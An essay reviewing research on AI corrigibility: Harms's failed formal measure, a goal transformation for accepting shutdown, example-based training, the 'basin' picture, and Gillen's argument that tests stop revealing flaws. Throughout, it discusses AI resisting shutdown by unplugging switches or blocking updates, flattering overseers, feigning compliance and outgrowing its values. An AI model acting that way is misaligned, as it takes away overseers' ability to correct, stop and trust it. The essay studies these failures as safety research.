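| Does the task | Accepts | 0 | 101 |

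Under the original goal, the AI does the task and ignores the person, or unplugs the switch if it can't ignore them. Under the transformed goal, it starts the task and stops when told to. Unplugging the switch would waste effort because the AI can reject the instruction without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than rejecting.

Hudson, at the University of Toronto, proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the AI performs as well as before until an update arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include avoiding updates as an end in itself, and the performance result also assumes that the world responds to the AI in the same way whatever its goal is. The corrigibility result covers only updates sent through approved channels. The transformed goal also doesn't discourage the AI from blocking updates in ways that don't set back that goal,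 so developers would have to make sure that interfering with the channel does set it back. Hudson reports that two gridworld experiments, one on shutdown and one on larger changes of goal, produced the intended behaviour.

The transformation contains no human values, so it has no baseline for an AI to exploit. But it inherits everything else from the original goal, including whether the AI obeys people or satisfies them and whether it may change what they want. If that goal rates a ruined world above the alternatives, the transformed AI will start ruining the world and stop only if somebody tells it to in time.

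## What the failure means for aiming at corrigibility

Harms gave up the formula, but in *Serious Flaws in CAST* he still thinks corrigibility is the least dangerous thing to aim a very capable AI at, though he would rather nobody built one yet. He gives the same reasons as in 2024, and neither depends on the formula. Corrigibility is simpler than human values, and developers have a better chance of recovering if they narrowly miss it.

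The failure slightly weakens the claim that corrigibility is a simple idea. Harms had written that his intuitive idea of corrigibility led straightforwardly to a formal measure, and if that measure had worked, it would have been some evidence that the idea is simple. On Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, Harms said he still doesn't know how to define corrigibility mathematically. His opponent, former MIRI research fellow Jeremy Gillen, said he had more trouble than Harms seeing a simple core to corrigibility.

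### Examples in place of a formula

In 2024, Harms preferred to have the AI imitate carefully chosen examples instead, because people can notice when something is wrong with an example. The formula's failure supports his view, since it gave the highest score to an AI that wrecks the world when a principal politely asks for paperclips, and nobody would write that as a training example.

But examples cover only the situations somebody wrote down, and the AI has to guess the rest. One reader worried that a dataset might mix several ideas of what "don't manipulate" means, so that which one the AI learned would depend on luck. The appendix to the 2025 paper by Potham and Harms contains dozens of short stories with a verdict on each, which readers can check for this problem. Language models already associate the word "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing many people's interests,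 so Potham and Harms use an invented word, "anapartistic", instead.

| Situation | What the agent does | Corrigible? |
|---|---|---|
| The principal tells it to kick a puppy | Asks why instead of doing it | No |
| The principal tells it to kill a burglar | Warns that this is irreversible, suggests disabling the burglar, and obeys when the principal insists | Yes |
| The principal gets drunk every Friday | Suggests stopping, offers a drug that would end the craving, and accepts a refusal | Yes |
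| The principal seems to need groceries | Buys their favourite foods without being asked | No |

A model could learn more than one rule from the puppy and burglar examples. A model that learnt to question irreversible orders would object to an order to put down a healthy dog, while one that learnt to question only orders that hurt people would obey it.

In the drinking story, which bears on manipulation, the agent decides against secretly drugging the principal, but it may offer a drug that changes what they want. If the principal accepted, the similarity factor would penalise the agent, because that factor ignores consent. In another story, men with guns ask where the principal is, and the agent misleads them without quite lying. The AI therefore has to learn that it is sometimes acceptable to mislead people, but not the principal. Two people produced these examples together. A larger dataset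 would need many contributors, who would probably bring more ideas of what counts as manipulation.

On Doom Debates, Harms suggested gauging how serious this is by asking many people, or many AIs, what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in a given situation. If nearly everyone gave the same answer, he would take that as strong evidence for a single simple concept, while widely varying answers would be evidence against it. The survey would be cheap to run, but agreement about familiar cases, such as those involving puppies and burglars, wouldn't guarantee agreement about situations nobody has met.

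Harms cares about having a single concept because he expects long lists of rules to fail. Someone who builds a ship from a list (keep the water out, add a mast, join the front to the back) may forget that ships capsize, while someone who understands seaworthiness might succeed on the first attempt. He hopes that an AI will treat the examples as pointers to a concept like this.

### The basin

Harms expected the first attempts at corrigibility to miss. His plan relied on Paul Christiano's picture of corrigibility as the bottom of a broad basin. In this picture, an AI that starts anywhere on the slope is corrigible enough to help its developers improve it, so each version ends up nearer the bottom.

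In the debate, Harms contrasted training for corrigibility with training an AI he calls Sleepy Bot, which wants only to switch itself off. If Sleepy Bot's training misses slightly, it may produce an AI that wants never to be switched on again and attacks everyone who could switch it on. If training for corrigibility misses slightly, the AI might discover that a certain input would make it try to take over the world. It might then tell its developers and suggest that they fix this. Harms doesn't claim that every miss would go so well, and he said that a bad one "eats you and your whole family".

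Gillen persuaded Harms that there is a problem with the basin idea. Two AIs can behave almost equally corrigibly even though developers would have to build them very differently. A small change to a network's parameters might make it much less corrigible, and a small improvement might require a very different network. Harms imagines that neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Developers with a nearly corrigible network would then seem almost finished, when they would actually need to switch to another kind of machine and build a new mind almost from nothing.

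Training by many tiny adjustments might still lead all the way to the bottom of the corrigibility basin. Harms calls this a significant extra assumption and isn't confident it's true. The process he described in 2024 also involved larger, deliberate redesigns, and he now thinks any of these could knock the AI out of the basin.

Skade didn't think this was fatal, since developers could take care to return the AI to the basin after a big change, and might not need big changes at all. He worried more about flattery. A clever AI will probably earn slightly more reward by telling its overseers what they like to hear than by being corrigible, so ordinary training would push it toward leaving the basin. He tentatively guessed that by default it would leave. He suggested, among other remedies, no longer updating the part of the AI that evaluates plans before it becomes clever enough to flatter successfully,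 while letting the other parts learn a little longer.

Another commenter asked how anybody could tell whether an AI was in the basin, and added that an AI doesn't sink deeper by itself, because it improves only when humans fix its problems. I think this is the strongest objection to the metaphor, because a ball rolls downhill even if nobody can see the slope, while developers have to notice a flaw before they can fix it.

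### When the warning signs run out

Harms's third concession is about noticing flaws. He credits it to conversations with Gillen and with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, though he wasn't sure Wentworth would endorse his account. If an engine makes a grinding noise, a mechanic can swap parts until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. Engineers normally find out by running the engine, but running a sufficiently powerful AI could be catastrophic. They would need a theory to work out what else to measure, just as a mechanic who understands combustion knows to check the exhaust.

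Gillen makes the full case in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He asks the reader to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship, testing it only on a lake, and then promising a customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and drag, but after that they reveal nothing more, and the builder has to work out what waves, salt and rust will do. The storm corresponds to an AI's situation after it has helped with ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does.

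He illustrates the hidden flaws with an example from human psychology. Some people behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, but they do this only when they think the mentor knows more than they do. They behave well until they outgrow the mentor. An AI with the same quirk would pass every test its developers gave it while it knew less than they did. Its written reasoning wouldn't reveal the quirk either, because the AI wouldn't yet have had the thought that triggers it.

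Retraining can make things worse. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to add examples of it to the training data and train against them. The behaviour disappears, but the developers don't know whether they removed its cause or taught the AI to pass the test. Gillen expects monitors to see ambiguous signs of trouble, developers to retrain until the signs stop, and everyone to trust the AI with more freedom. An honest AI could help, but it would be guessing about its own future for most of the changes that matter, much as the researchers are.

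He thinks corrigibility has almost no chance of surviving this process. He reached that estimate by listing design flaws that no test would catch and guessing how likely each was. He admits that searching for flaws may exaggerate the risk and that his understanding of future AIs is incomplete. His account of why tests stop being informative is convincing, but his near-certainty depends on guesses about AIs that don't exist yet.

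Readers questioned the weakest step, the claim that an AI goes straight from having no sign of a problem to no longer wanting to report it. One asked why there couldn't be a stage in between, when the AI has begun to change and warns people. Gillen accepted this for gradual changes but thought most would be abrupt, since people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse a habit. Others replied that people keep habits long after disowning them, and that believers often lose their religion in stages, during which a pastor can intervene. Gillen agreed that the developers would be in the pastor's position and that intervening sometimes works. He also thought that an AI doing AI research would have far more ways to change itself than a person trying to break a habit.

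Another reader asked whether the argument assumes that the AI has no underlying corrigible motive. Gillen answered that many different motives would pass the same tests, so training is unlikely to produce exactly the right one. This is his real disagreement with Harms. If corrigibility is much simpler than the alternatives, training is more likely to produce it.

Harms and Gillen agree about much else. In the debate, Gillen said he would choose corrigibility over human values as a target, because success would leave room to correct other mistakes, but that the choice makes no difference with current methods. Harms conceded that getting companies to adopt his target wouldn't change his estimate of the danger. He put the chance of catastrophe above 80% and probably below 95% if development continues on its present course, and Gillen put it between 90% and 99%. Harms still counts the target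 as progress, because it leaves five problems to solve instead of six. Gillen's internet connection failed partway through, so Shapira and Harms presented his later arguments for him, and he gave few direct replies.

### Corrigible up to a point

Skade answered that corrigibility doesn't have to last. He wants it because people could get useful work out of corrigible AIs more safely than out of flatterers or schemers, and he doesn't expect it to survive in much more capable AIs. An AI that comes to see itself as existing in many places at once may no longer find it natural to care about a principal's short-term wishes. He thinks this could happen at about the ability of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, if the AI is doing alignment research, because studying how an AI might outgrow its values is close to outgrowing them. He would rather have it work on biotechnology for raising human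 intelligence.

He gave a 10–75% chance that a serious attempt, much better than the leading companies seemed likely to make, would produce a corrigible AI 5.5 standard deviations above the human average. On a normal curve, that is about one person in 50 million. He said the range was so wide because he hadn't thought about it much. Such an AI could at least tell the people in charge that their methods were inadequate and that they needed international cooperation to gain time.

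Keeping the AI within safe limits avoids part of Gillen's argument, but it makes safety depend on developers knowing where those limits are and stopping there. A company with a useful and obedient AI would have a strong commercial incentive to go further.

### What a theory would be for

If developers train with examples, losing the formula seems to matter little. Harms now says that developers without a good theory will end up with something that looks increasingly safe but isn't, but he means a theory of how minds work, which would predict how an AI's goals hold up as it learns. His formula instead defined the behaviour that developers want. Even with a perfect definition, they wouldn't have known whether a trained network would still fit it after ten research projects.

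Most of what would make Gillen optimistic concerns the AI itself. He wants to read an AI's beliefs and desires and verify that they are the real ones, to know how much evidence it needs before it replaces part of its own reasoning, and to predict how its values drift as it learns. He thinks this will take a pause in development and designs that are easier to understand than today's.

Developers would still need a definition of corrigibility to decide whether a surprising action is a flaw. Harms's formula would have failed at this even as a test that nobody trained on. It scored a ruinous AI above an obedient one, so a developer who trusted it would have tried to correct the obedient one.

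The history of the formula also shows an advantage of working on paper. The formula passed the cases Harms tried and failed on one he hadn't thought of. But once he found the failure, he could trace it to a minus sign, and anyone can calculate what each repair would do. Developers who find strange behaviour in a large neural network usually can't trace its cause or calculate what a repair would do.

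### Experiments

Potham and Harms proposed four phases of experiments in June 2025. The paper reports no results.

1. Compare ways of training a language model to have corrigibility as its only goal. Besides reward from a formal measure, these include fine-tuning on examples, learning from human or AI preferences, and adversarial training. This phase also compares ways for the model to keep track of what its principal wants, such as a written prompt or an external memory.
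2. Apply the methods that work to models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and check whether the behaviour survives further training in other skills.
3. Have the principal tell the model how to treat other people, for instance to be helpful and honest with users, and then give it a conflicting order to see which it follows.
4. Test whether the model accepts shutdown and changes to its goals, whether it only pretends to comply, and whether it turns on its principal in simulations where doing so would pay.

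The second phase comes closest to Gillen's worry, because it changes the model after the corrigibility training and looks for damage. A failure there would be informative, but success would be weaker evidence, since these models wouldn't have redesigned themselves or run research projects. The paper treats the basin as a hypothesis, but none of the phases tests it directly by making a model slightly incorrigible on purpose and seeing whether the model helps its developers repair it.

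When Harms spoke to Wilbin in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. The closest is an experiment in which Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid to unlock a door for a simulated person. As in the proposal, they trained on a formal measure, but they used their own measure and the robot wasn't a language model.
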